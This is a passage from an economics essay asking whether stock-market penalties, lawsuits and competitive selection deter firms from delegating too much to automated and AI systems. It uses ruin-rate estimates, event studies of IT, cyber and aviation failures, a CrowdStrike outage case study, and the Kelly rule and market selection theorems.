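The rate of ruin can be guessed for automated trading, where a ruined firm is hard to hide. Suppose that between 100 and 1,000 firms worldwide automated their trading about as heavily as Knight and HanMag over the 15 years from 2010, for a total of 1,500 to 15,000 firm-years. With two ruined firms, the yearly rate is between 0.013 and 0.13 percent. The true rate could be 3.6 times higher and still have produced only two cases by chance, which would raise the upper figure to about 0.5 percent.

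Even that only just reaches the bottom of the break-even range of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Over 1,500 firm-years, a rate of 0.5 percent would mean seven or eight ruined firms, so five or six would have to be missing from the record. That is conceivable for small brokers in lightly reported markets. Over 15,000 firm-years, the same rate would mean 75 ruined firms, and it is not conceivable that nearly all of them are missing.

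Clean records at a small group of firms cannot establish that the rate of ruin is below the break-even range. If none of Park's 29 brokers had failed in five years, the record would cover about 145 firm-years without a ruin. A true rate of 2 percent a year, which is above the whole break-even range, would still produce such a record one time in twenty.

Losses that a firm survives do much less to offset the gains from delegating. If delegating adds 1 percent a year to growth, and we use Zillow's cash and investments as a crude measure of its size, a loss like Zillow's would have to recur about every 18 years to cancel the gain.

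Nobody can yet responsibly estimate how often AI agent failures ruin the firms that use them. The publicised cases include no ruined firm, but most companies have used agents for a year or two at most, usually on tasks where somebody could restore the data. That record is weak evidence about the risk from agents that control payments or run whole departments. The number of firms exposed is also unknown and growing quickly.

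Evidence from trading suggests that ruin is too rare to stop firms from delegating where the gains are large, though it may be frequent enough to keep safeguards that cost very little in place. At a ruin rate of 0.13 percent a year, dropping a safeguard is worthwhile only if it adds more than that to annual growth. For a firm with $1 billion of revenue, that is roughly $1.3 million a year, which would comfortably pay for a second technician to check each software release but not for people to approve the trades.

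## How stock markets react to safety and technology failures

Few automation failures ruin a firm, so markets will do little to discourage over-delegation unless they also penalize the firms that survive. The most visible penalty is a fall in share price. Knight Capital's shares fell 75 percent in two days, but that was exceptional. After a typical IT failure, cyberattack or plane crash, a listed company loses between zero and about 2 percent of its value.

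### How an event study works

A share can fall on the day of a failure simply because the whole market fell. Researchers separate the two with an event study. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually over several months before the event. This relationship, called the market model, gives an expected return for each day, and they subtract it from the actual return. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula:

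$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return, $\alpha$ is the share's usual daily drift, and $\beta$ is how strongly the share moves with the market. The part in brackets is the expected return. Subtracting it from the actual return gives the abnormal return, $AR_t$. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of abnormal returns over the days around the event.

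Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits that its pricing software has overcharged customers. Its $\alpha$ is 0.02 percent and its $\beta$ is 1.2:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.00% | 0.02% | −0.10% | −0.12% |
| Day of the news | −1.00% | −1.18% | −4.00% | −2.82% |
| After the news | +0.50% | 0.62% | +0.30% | −0.32% |

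The cumulative abnormal return is −3.26 percent, or a loss of $326 million.

A single result like this is weak evidence, because shares also move for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore average over many events, but the average can look more certain than it is if the events happen close together. For example, *Airline Stock Market Reaction to CrowdStrike IT Outage* finds that airline shares fell around the outage of July 2024. The airlines were all exposed to the same fuel prices and travel news that week, so each airline's fall is not independent evidence of the outage's effect.

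A common correction divides the t-statistic by $\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}$, where $n$ is the number of firms and $r$ is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. The t-statistic is the average effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. With 48 firms and a correlation of only 0.012, the correction reduces a t-statistic of 2.3 to 1.8. With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.1, it reduces 2.3 to 0.7.

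A further difficulty is that news about AI can move the benchmark index itself, according to *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle. If one company's AI failure drags down the whole technology sector, comparing the company with that sector understates its loss.

### Failures of IT and AI systems

*Effects of information technology failures on the market value of firms* (Bharadwaj, Keil and Mähring, 2009) covers 213 newspaper reports of IT failures at listed companies over ten years. Over two days, share prices fell on average 2 percent below what would otherwise have been expected. They fell further after severe failures and at firms that had already had IT failures. They also fell more when a new system failed during its introduction than when an existing one broke down, so investors may worry more about a failed automation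 project than about an outage in a system that usually works. Newspapers tend to report large or embarrassing failures, so the average fall for all IT failures is probably below 2 percent.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices again fell, with larger drops at smaller firms and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy hurt prices most, followed by failures of safety, then privacy, then fairness. This ranking is a reason to doubt that investors will protect the public. An inaccurate product drives away paying customers, but much of the harm from an unfair one falls on people who never bought it, such as rejected job applicants.

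Both studies measure the stock market penalty for failing, which also falls on careful firms that have bad luck. Neither compares firms that had kept human oversight with firms that had dropped it.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average abnormal loss of 21 percent at five American banks and financial firms after AI incidents. Five firms are weak evidence because one of them can dominate the average. If four had lost 5 percent and the fifth 85 percent, the average would also be 21 percent. The study also links AI incidents to weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, but firms already in trouble may have more incidents.

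A few companies can easily distort the average market reaction. Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* tracks share prices after 48 filings in which American companies disclosed a cyber incident, as the SEC requires when an incident is serious enough to matter to investors. Prices fell 3.1 percent on average in five days. The four filings by industrial companies averaged a 21 percent fall, and without them the average fall is only 1.4 percent. One company also distorted the results when its shares dropped nearly 62 percent on the eighth day, for reasons not directly linked to its cyber incident. It soon filed for bankruptcy.

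### Cyber incidents

Researchers have studied cyber incidents far more than AI failures. The comparison is imperfect, because an outside attacker causes many of them, but they do show how investors react when a company loses control of its systems. Three larger studies are Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, and Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*. All three measure abnormal returns over the three days around the news:

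| Study | Period | Incidents | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 2005–2014 | 188 | −0.76% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 2012–2022 | 167 | −0.74% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 2012–2022 | 776 | −0.30% |

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report that firms lose $309 million on the day news of an attack appears. That is only 0.15 percent of the value of the average company in their sample, which was worth $206 billion. For a company worth $2 billion, the same percentage would be about $3 million. The effect fades and is no longer statistically significant over eleven days, partly because longer windows contain more noise. Individual results over three days ranged from a fall of 28 percent to a rise of 33 percent.

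Maréchal and colleagues doubt that the average effect exists. They find a fall of 0.89 percent, which shrinks to 0.74 percent after they adjust for the market, company size and how cheap the shares are. In a subset of 126 incidents, the uncorrected t-statistic was −2.6. Allowing for correlation between firms brought it to −2.1, and also allowing for larger price swings around an incident brought it to −1.2, well short of significance. The correction for correlation may be too strict, since incidents on different days are less likely to share the same shocks. The correction for price swings matters more, and the earlier studies they review mostly left it out.

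A statistically insignificant average can hide a few large losses. In the same study, shares fell about 1.3 percent after data breaches, although this result is only weakly significant. The average breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion and the median breach $105 million, so a small number of huge losses account for most of the total. Kamiya and colleagues also found that shares fell 1.12 percent when attackers took customers' financial information or Social Security numbers, but did not fall significantly after other attacks.

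Two further results from that research favour the market-discipline view. The later version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), found that shareholders lose much more than the attack's direct costs, so investors must expect other damage, such as lost customers. The 2018 version found that the fall was 6 percentage points worse at firms whose boards showed no sign of monitoring risk. That is a large reward for oversight, if oversight is the cause. But firms with attentive boards are probably better run in other ways, and a board committee is very different from a person who can stop a faulty system.

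Studies disagree about whether investors punish repeated failures more. Bharadwaj et al. and Kamiya et al. found that they do, while Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found the largest losses after a first attack. If the first failure does bring the largest loss, a firm that has already had one can expect to lose less from the next.

### Accidents that kill people

Market discipline appears weak in aviation, even though airlines cannot hide a crash and passengers have every reason to care about safety. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs, so the main commercial threat is that passengers will go elsewhere. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found little or no loss of demand after crashes before American airline deregulation, and only weak signs of it afterwards. Airlines' share prices fell, but by very little compared with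 the accident's total cost to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average loss in share value at $4.5 million.

Investors seem to care about fault. The magazine Regulation (1987) described a study in which an airline lost 2.4 percent of its value, or $7.3 million, after a crash caused by pilot error, and nothing after other crashes. Aircraft makers lose nearly 0.5 percent after a typical accident, and *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) found that the reaction differs strikingly depending on whether the manufacturer might be to blame. The effect may have weakened since. *Turbulence Ahead?*, a student thesis (Businskyte, 2025), found no significant average reaction to accidents between 2015 and 2025.

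Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, explains what such losses do to an airline's choices. Its expected safety cost per flight is

$$ESC(S) = e(S) + (1-S)D$$

where $S$ is the chance that the flight avoids a crash, $e(S)$ is spending on prevention, and $D$ is what a crash would cost the airline, including lost revenue and dearer capital. The airline keeps adding safety measures until the next one costs more than it saves in expected crash losses. It would go further if passengers paid extra for a safer airline, but passengers can't easily tell which airlines are safer. Most airlines therefore don't compete on safety, and a small $D$ leaves them with a weak commercial reason to exceed the usual standard.

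Chemical accidents have led to heavier losses. *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005, half of which killed or seriously injured someone. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their value in two days. Each casualty was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of $1 billion. Explosions that hurt more people also tend to destroy more of the plant and bring more lawsuits, so the loss per casualty isn't the value investors place on a life. The results do show that investors distinguish between minor and serious accidents.

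The losses may also grow. Laguna (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?*, reports a fall of roughly 12 percent six months after such accidents. Estimates over long windows are less reliable, though, because an error of 0.05 percentage points in the expected daily return would add up to about 6 points over six months.

### The market's reward for adopting AI

Share prices in Europe barely move, on average, when companies announce that they are adopting AI. If they jumped, a small penalty for failure would do little to restrain managers. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) found an average fall of 0.18 percent over three days across 526 announcements by large companies. The reaction was less negative when the company named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists. In Britain, *The Effect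 of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) found a rise of 0.11 percent across 138 announcements, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An event study measures only how share prices react to unexpected news. Investors already expect large companies to adopt AI, so share prices may include the gains long before any press release. A better test is an unexpected change in the cost of AI, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a powerful open model in January 2025. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2 percent relative to firms with low exposure.

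That gain is smaller than the average loss after an IT failure. But if a company gains 1.2 percent from using more AI and would lose 2 percent from a failure, using more AI raises its expected value unless the added chance of such a failure is more than 60 percent. Firms can also get some of that 1.2 percent while keeping their reviewers.

### What a 2 percent fall can do

If a company worth $10 billion expects a failure to lower its stock price by 2 percent, its shareholders stand to lose $200 million. Reviewers who cut the yearly chance of failure from 6 percent to 1 percent would then save shareholders an expected $10 million a year. If the expected fall is 0.3 percent, the saving is $1.5 million a year, which would still pay for release checks and a few monitoring staff.

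Investors may also penalise weak risk management before anything goes wrong, by demanding a higher return. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, model the yearly chance $p$ of an AI disaster and the firm's value $V$ as

$$p = p_0 + \eta z(1-s)^2 \qquad\qquad V = \frac{\bar{\pi} - pL}{r + \lambda}$$

where $z$ is how much AI the firm uses, $s$ is the quality of its risk management from 0 to 1, $p_0$ is the chance of disaster without AI, and $\eta$ is how strongly AI use raises it. In the second equation, $\bar{\pi}$ is normal cash flow, $L$ is the loss in a disaster, $r$ is the usual required return, and $\lambda$ is the extra return investors demand for bearing tail risk. A careless firm loses value twice, through higher expected losses and through a higher cost of capital. Because of the square, the worst firms gain most from improving. If $p_0$ is 1 percent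 and $\eta z$ is 4 percent, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 5 to 2 percent, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes only one more point.

To test the model, Ceccarelli and Wang used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the promise and dangers of AI obvious to investors. They measured risk management with ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. Over two weeks, the stocks of the lowest-scoring companies did about 4 percentage points worse than those of the highest-scoring ones. The link was strongest for scores on data privacy and security. Changes in analysts' earnings forecasts didn't differ between the two groups, but options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for the low-scoring companies. This suggests that investors were demanding more compensation for risk.

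The effect on the cost of capital is modest. If a company has steady cash flow and its investors require an 8 percent return, a 4 percent fall in its value implies that they now require about 8.3 percent. A few marginal investments would no longer be worthwhile, but most would go ahead.

Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought firms with low risk-management scores and bet against those with high scores returned around 55 percent in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang treat this return as compensation for bearing tail risk. It could also mean that the feared disasters did not happen, so investors who had backed weaker risk management did very well. That would encourage the weak risk management that the penalty was supposed to deter.

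After cyberattacks that exposed customers' financial data, boards cut the share of chief executives' pay that came from bonuses, according to Kamiya and colleagues. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), a summary of their research, reports that stock option awards fell 6.6 percent over three years while grants of restricted stock rose 10.4 percent. Options reward gains without exposing the holder to equal losses, so this shift gives executives less reason to take risks. But attacked firms were not significantly more likely to replace their chief executive.

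An attack rarely threatens a firm's survival. The same research found that attacked firms had lower credit ratings for three years and a higher probability of bankruptcy, but almost none were short of money before the attack. A 2 percent loss also does little to slow the spread of delegation. If delegating adds 1 percent a year to a firm's growth, the loss would have to recur about every two years to cancel the gain.

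Careful rivals must also benefit from a careless firm's failure for selection to favour caution, and often they don't. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* finds that an attack on one company also lowers the share prices of others in its industry. Durongkadej and colleagues found a fall of 0.13 percent across the financial industry after AI incidents. Rivals can gain when the fault clearly belongs to one company. Airbus and Embraer gained while Boeing fell after a series of incidents in 2024, according to Martins, Cró and Moutinho (2025). An AI failure would help cautious competitors in the same way only if investors believed they were safer.

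## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and its aftermath

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and caused the largest IT outage in history. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they use every day. Nobody seriously disputed that the update was CrowdStrike's, and rivals rarely get a better chance to take a company's customers. Yet CrowdStrike kept nearly all of them, and by November 2026 its shares traded at about 2.7 times their pre-outage price.

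### How one file crashed so many computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for attacks. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code only in full releases, after long testing. Attackers change their methods faster than that, so the company also sends out content updates, small files that specify new behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files contain data, not code, and are separate from the sensor's AI models. Customers who installed Falcon were letting CrowdStrike change what their computers did without their staff approving each change.

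CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a counting error that went unnoticed for five months:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The template for these detections listed 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike tested the template with a wildcard in the 21st position, meaning that anything would match. The sensor never had to look at the missing item, so no test failed. The first few updates that used the template had the same wildcard, and they worked too.
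3. On 19 July CrowdStrike prepared two new sets of detection rules. One of them required the sensor to check the 21st item.
4. An automated checker, the Content Validator, compared the new file with the template. The template listed 21 items, so the file passed.
5. CrowdStrike sent the file out without trying it on a small group of machines first.
6. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. It read past the end of the list and the computer crashed.

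When this error occurs in an ordinary program, only that program crashes. Falcon's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can block malicious software before harm is done. Windows cannot safely continue after such an error in the kernel, so it stops the whole computer. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*.

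Like the old code at Knight Capital, the error was harmless until a routine change activated it. The fifth step turned it into a worldwide outage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers, disrupting some customers without causing an international outage. CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because customers are exposed while they wait for a new detection rule, but an hour's delay seems a small drawback by comparison.

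CrowdStrike issued a corrected file 78 minutes after the faulty one (Costa, 2025, *The Impact of the CrowdStrike Incident in the Stock Market*). This protected computers that had not yet received the faulty file, but did little for most of those that had already crashed. The sensor's kernel driver loads early when Windows starts, so these computers would restart, read the faulty file and crash again, usually before they could download the corrected one. Somebody typically had to start each machine in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines required a recovery key first.

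Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected over 8.5 million machines. If each had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. Many machines were back within hours, and about 99 percent of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

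### What customers, insurers and CrowdStrike lost

Customers lost by far the most. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 firms, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. That estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign ones and the public, so the full cost was higher. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled some 7,000 flights, far more than any other U.S. airline, puts its loss at about $500 million.

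Insurers paid part of the customers' losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Business interruption policies often start paying only after a waiting period of several hours, and many firms had bought little coverage.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, shows outage expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year. The total is about $178 million, or 3 percent of the Fortune 500's estimated loss. The company also gave customers discounts and free products, called customer commitment packages, which it expected to reduce subscription revenue by about $30 million in each of the two quarters after their introduction.

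Airlines' shareholders paid as well, though perhaps only briefly. Costa's dissertation is the fuller version of the airline event study already mentioned, and it covers 76 listed airlines:

| Trading days around 19 July | Average abnormal return | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| One day before to one day after | −1.59% | Yes |
| Two days before to two days after | −2.04% | Yes |
| Day of the outage to three days after | −1.87% | Yes |
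| Day of the outage to four days after | −0.46% | No |

The median five-day fall was only 0.55 percent, so a minority of airlines suffered most of the damage. Costa finds that Asian airlines barely moved over three days, while airlines elsewhere, where CrowdStrike has more customers, fell 3.0 percent. This makes sense, but the regional results need some caution because another split in the dissertation, between airlines in CrowdStrike's main markets and all others, gives averages that do not combine to the overall figure. Airlines that were larger, more profitable or better rated for cybersecurity held up better.

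### The fall and the recovery

CrowdStrike's shares closed at $343 on the day before the outage and fell to a low of about $201 on 5 August, a drop of 41 percent that erased roughly $35 billion in market value. Part of the drop reflected a worldwide sell-off that day, which left the Nasdaq Composite index about 9 percent below its level on the day before the outage. Even so, shareholders' paper losses were briefly several times the actual losses of Fortune 500 companies from the outage. Shareholders presumably feared that customers would leave and that courts would make CrowdStrike pay.

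By late November 2024 CrowdStrike's shares were back above their price before the outage. That price equals about $86 today, because the company split each share into four in July 2026. The shares stood at about $229 before CrowdStrike announced on 23 November 2026 that it would buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares. The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's shares fell almost 8 percent that morning before the market opened. The fall reduced the company's market value by some $18 billion, about a hundred times its outage expenses.

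A high share price doesn't prove that the outage cost CrowdStrike nothing. Demand for security software has grown with AI, and the company might have been worth still more without the outage. Sales to customers are a better measure. CrowdStrike reports net new recurring revenue, the yearly subscriptions it adds in a quarter minus those it loses:

| Quarter ending in October | Net new recurring revenue | Change on a year earlier |
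|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $223 million | |
| 2024 | $153 million | −31% |
| 2025 | $265 million | +73% |
| 2026 | $419 million | +58% |

The outage hurt sales for at least one quarter. Some of the 2024 shortfall came from the free products in the commitment packages. Sales recovered quickly, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that growth in total recurring revenue had accelerated for five quarters in a row.

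Few existing customers left CrowdStrike. Its gross retention rate, the share of recurring revenue it keeps from existing customers before counting extra sales to them, stayed at 97 percent through the year to January 2026. Rivals' shares rose briefly. On the day of the outage, SentinelOne, a smaller competitor, gained about 8 percent and Palo Alto Networks about 2 percent. These rivals no doubt won some accounts, but CrowdStrike's high retention rate means they can't have taken much of its revenue.

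### The lawsuits

Most of the people who sued CrowdStrike have lost so far. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the airline passengers' class action in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike, the judge held that the Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services, even against a software company. An appeals panel also rejected the case, and in June 2026 the passengers asked the full court to rehear it (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

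Investors lost their suit against CrowdStrike too. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that their complaint failed to show that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless about whether their statements were true. The investors had also alleged that the company's culture put speed first to maximise profits. They did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

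The most serious lawsuit is Delta's, filed in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike sued Delta the same day, blaming the airline's negligence for the scale of its cancellations. In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass but dismissed part of its fraud claim. On gross negligence, the judge decided only that Delta's allegations would meet the standard if true. In March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

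Delta's case for gross negligence rests largely on the missing safeguards. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike sent the update "without staged deployments" and with hardly any testing. Security vendors' contracts usually exclude or cap damages of this kind, an expert told Security Management, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers. The gross negligence charge matters because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract protect a company from liability for it. According to Gizmodo, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company to owe Delta nothing or, at worst, "single-digit millions of dollars", which would be less than 2 percent of what Delta says it lost.

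CrowdStrike also has a fair argument that Delta made its own losses worse, since other airlines used the same software and recovered sooner. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta for having old IT systems and refusing help, while Delta's chief executive told CNBC that the airline depended on Windows more than others did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, as Fortune (2024) reported. Delta also faces claims from its customers, and in January 2026 a judge allowed them to revive some of those claims, according to Caulder (2026) in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*.

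### Why customers stayed

The difficulty of switching is the obvious explanation for why customers stayed. A large company may have Falcon on tens of thousands of computers, and replacing it takes months, during which attackers might find a gap. CrowdStrike also sells many products under a single flexible licence, which makes leaving harder. If contracts alone had kept customers, retention should have dropped as those contracts expired, but CrowdStrike reported that it rose in the quarter to July 2026, two years after the outage.

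In that same quarter, CrowdStrike also reported record new recurring revenue from first-time customers. Switching costs can't explain these sales, because the buyers had no Falcon sensors to remove and could have chosen a rival almost as easily. They must have thought the product was worth having despite the outage.

Some customers probably relied on CrowdStrike's record of stopping attacks. The outage shut computers down but did not let attackers in, and a buyer might reasonably prefer a vendor that caused one major outage to one that misses intrusions. CrowdStrike's record with updates was weaker, since its software had already crashed some Linux servers earlier in 2024.

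CrowdStrike's response also helped. The company apologised "unreservedly" and published its full technical account 18 days after the outage. Its president, Michael Sentonas, went to a hacker conference to accept a joke award for the year's most epic failure. But such openness can create legal risk. The judge who let Delta's suit continue cited Sentonas's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Firms watching this case may say less about their own failures, which would make those failures harder for customers to judge.

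Finally, buyers may have believed that a rival could fail in the same way. According to CrowdStrike's technical account, Windows security products commonly use kernel drivers, so moving to a competitor might not have removed the danger. Buyers needed to know which vendors released their content updates in stages, but that is hard to see from outside. Without this information, a customer can't tell whether a competitor has avoided a similar outage through care or luck, and so has little reason to switch.

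It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. The new customers are the best evidence that lock-in was not the only cause, but they signed up during a boom in security spending and after CrowdStrike had fixed the fault. They do not show how buyers would have reacted to a second outage.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within weeks. By 27 July 2024 it had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list, and another that compares the number of items in a template with the number the code supplies. It corrected the Content Validator and began testing every new set of detection rules, not just the first one for each template. It also hired two outside firms to review its code.

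The most important change was to the release process. New rules now go first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a pause at each stage to collect data on crashes and other problems. Customers can also choose where and when to accept content updates. This gives people back some control, mostly over timing, but nobody has to approve each detection rule. The sensor still uses a kernel driver, and CrowdStrike says Windows needs significant work before a strong security product can do without one.

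The penalty was large enough to get this known fault fixed, and a heavier one would have added little. The remedies were cheap compared with $178 million, and CrowdStrike had every reason to adopt them before it knew how customers or courts would react.

The penalty looks much too small to motivate a company to look for the next fault. Suppose a company like CrowdStrike has a 2 percent yearly chance of another such outage. The first outage cost it about $240 million in expenses and late-2024 discounts, so removing the risk would save it $4.8 million a year, or only about $14 million even if lost sales tripled the cost. Its Fortune 500 customers would save $108 million a year. A $50 million safeguard would therefore be worth the money to the customers but not to the company, unless customers paid extra for it.

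Fear of a falling share price could close some of that gap, since a 41 percent drop frightens any chief executive. But investors have now seen that anyone who bought at the August 2024 low had more than quadrupled their money by November 2026, and more of them may buy after the next outage of this kind.

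## Whether competition eliminates strategies that risk ruin

CrowdStrike recovered from one spectacular failure, but the hope is that competition will check over-delegation across whole industries over decades. According to economists' market selection hypothesis, competition leaves only the firms that act as if they were maximising profit, whatever their actual reasoning. On this view, if reckless delegation loses money on average, reckless firms should disappear even if nobody notices the danger.

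The theorems on this subject support the hypothesis only under strict conditions. Most of them concern investors rather than firms, and some imply that people who take too much risk can end up with most of the money.

### Alchian and Friedman

Milton Friedman's version of the hypothesis is stronger than Alchian's, which requires a firm only to beat its actual rivals. Friedman expected any business that fell short of maximising profit to lose resources and survive only if outsiders kept adding more. As Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*, Stephen Enke tried to connect the two versions in 1951 by arguing that active competition would eventually leave only firms that had come close to the best possible position, through luck or skill.

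A firm can survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years, with heirs taking over. A firm that has run unsupervised software for twenty years may also have survived by luck. To find out, we would need to know how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their bets were.

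"Maximising profit" is also ambiguous when profits are uncertain. Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which of two choices maximises profit when one has a higher average profit and the other a smaller spread of outcomes. Dropping human oversight usually involves this kind of choice, because it raises profit in most years but adds a small chance of disaster.

### The Kelly rule

A rule from gambling, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives one way to choose. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler stakes the same fraction $f$ of her wealth every time, so a win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. Her long-run growth rate per bet is the expected logarithm of that multiplier:

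$$G(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that makes $G$ as large as possible, which here is 20 percent.

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | $3 |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss | $0 |

The gambler who stakes everything has the highest expected wealth, about $8.3 billion after 100 bets, but only because she has a tiny chance of winning an enormous sum. She will almost certainly be broke within a few bets.

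Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that a similar rule wins in a market where investors' own trades set the prices. The key condition is that everyone saves the same share of their wealth. Investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth then eventually hold all the wealth in the market. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that if nobody follows this rule, the investors who prosper most may not be the best predictors. A rational investor who is too cautious can lose to one with mistaken beliefs. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, explain that this happens when the mistakes bring the second investor's portfolio closer to the one the winning rule prescribes.

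The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, seems to favour caution about delegating to AI. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a firm that followed the rule would refuse any bet that might ruin it completely, however good the odds.

But a group can prosper from bets that ruin its members. If a thousand gamblers each stake half their wealth on separate coins every round, nearly all of them will eventually lose almost everything. For the first couple of dozen rounds, though, their combined wealth grows by roughly 10 percent a round, because a few winning streaks outweigh the losses. Delegating firms are in the same position as long as their failures are independent, which is why the break-even failure rate uses a plain average instead of a logarithm.

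Investors who spread their money across many firms can also ignore the ruin of any one of them. Suppose delegating adds 5 percent a year to a firm's growth and brings an independent 1 percent yearly chance of ruin. Under the Kelly rule, an investor with her whole fortune in one such firm should forbid it to delegate. An investor with money in a thousand of them gains about 4 percent a year (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395) at little risk, so she should want them all to delegate. Selection may therefore favour investors who push firms to risk ruin.

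### Investors who underrate disaster

The 1992 result took saving as given, but Sandroni let investors choose how much to save and reached a conclusion much closer to Friedman's. If all investors are equally patient and some predict accurately, the others lose their wealth in the long run. This result also requires that total resources stay within fixed bounds and that markets be complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible event (Beker 2016, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*). Under these conditions, attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives.

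Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any allocation in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. For the simple case where each period's events are independent of the last, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each investor $i$ a survival index:

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_k \rho_k \ln\frac{\rho_k}{\rho_k^i}$$

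Here $\beta_i$ is the investor's discount factor, the weight she gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. $\rho_k$ is the true probability of event $k$, and $\rho_k^i$ is the probability she assigns to it. The sum measures how far her beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

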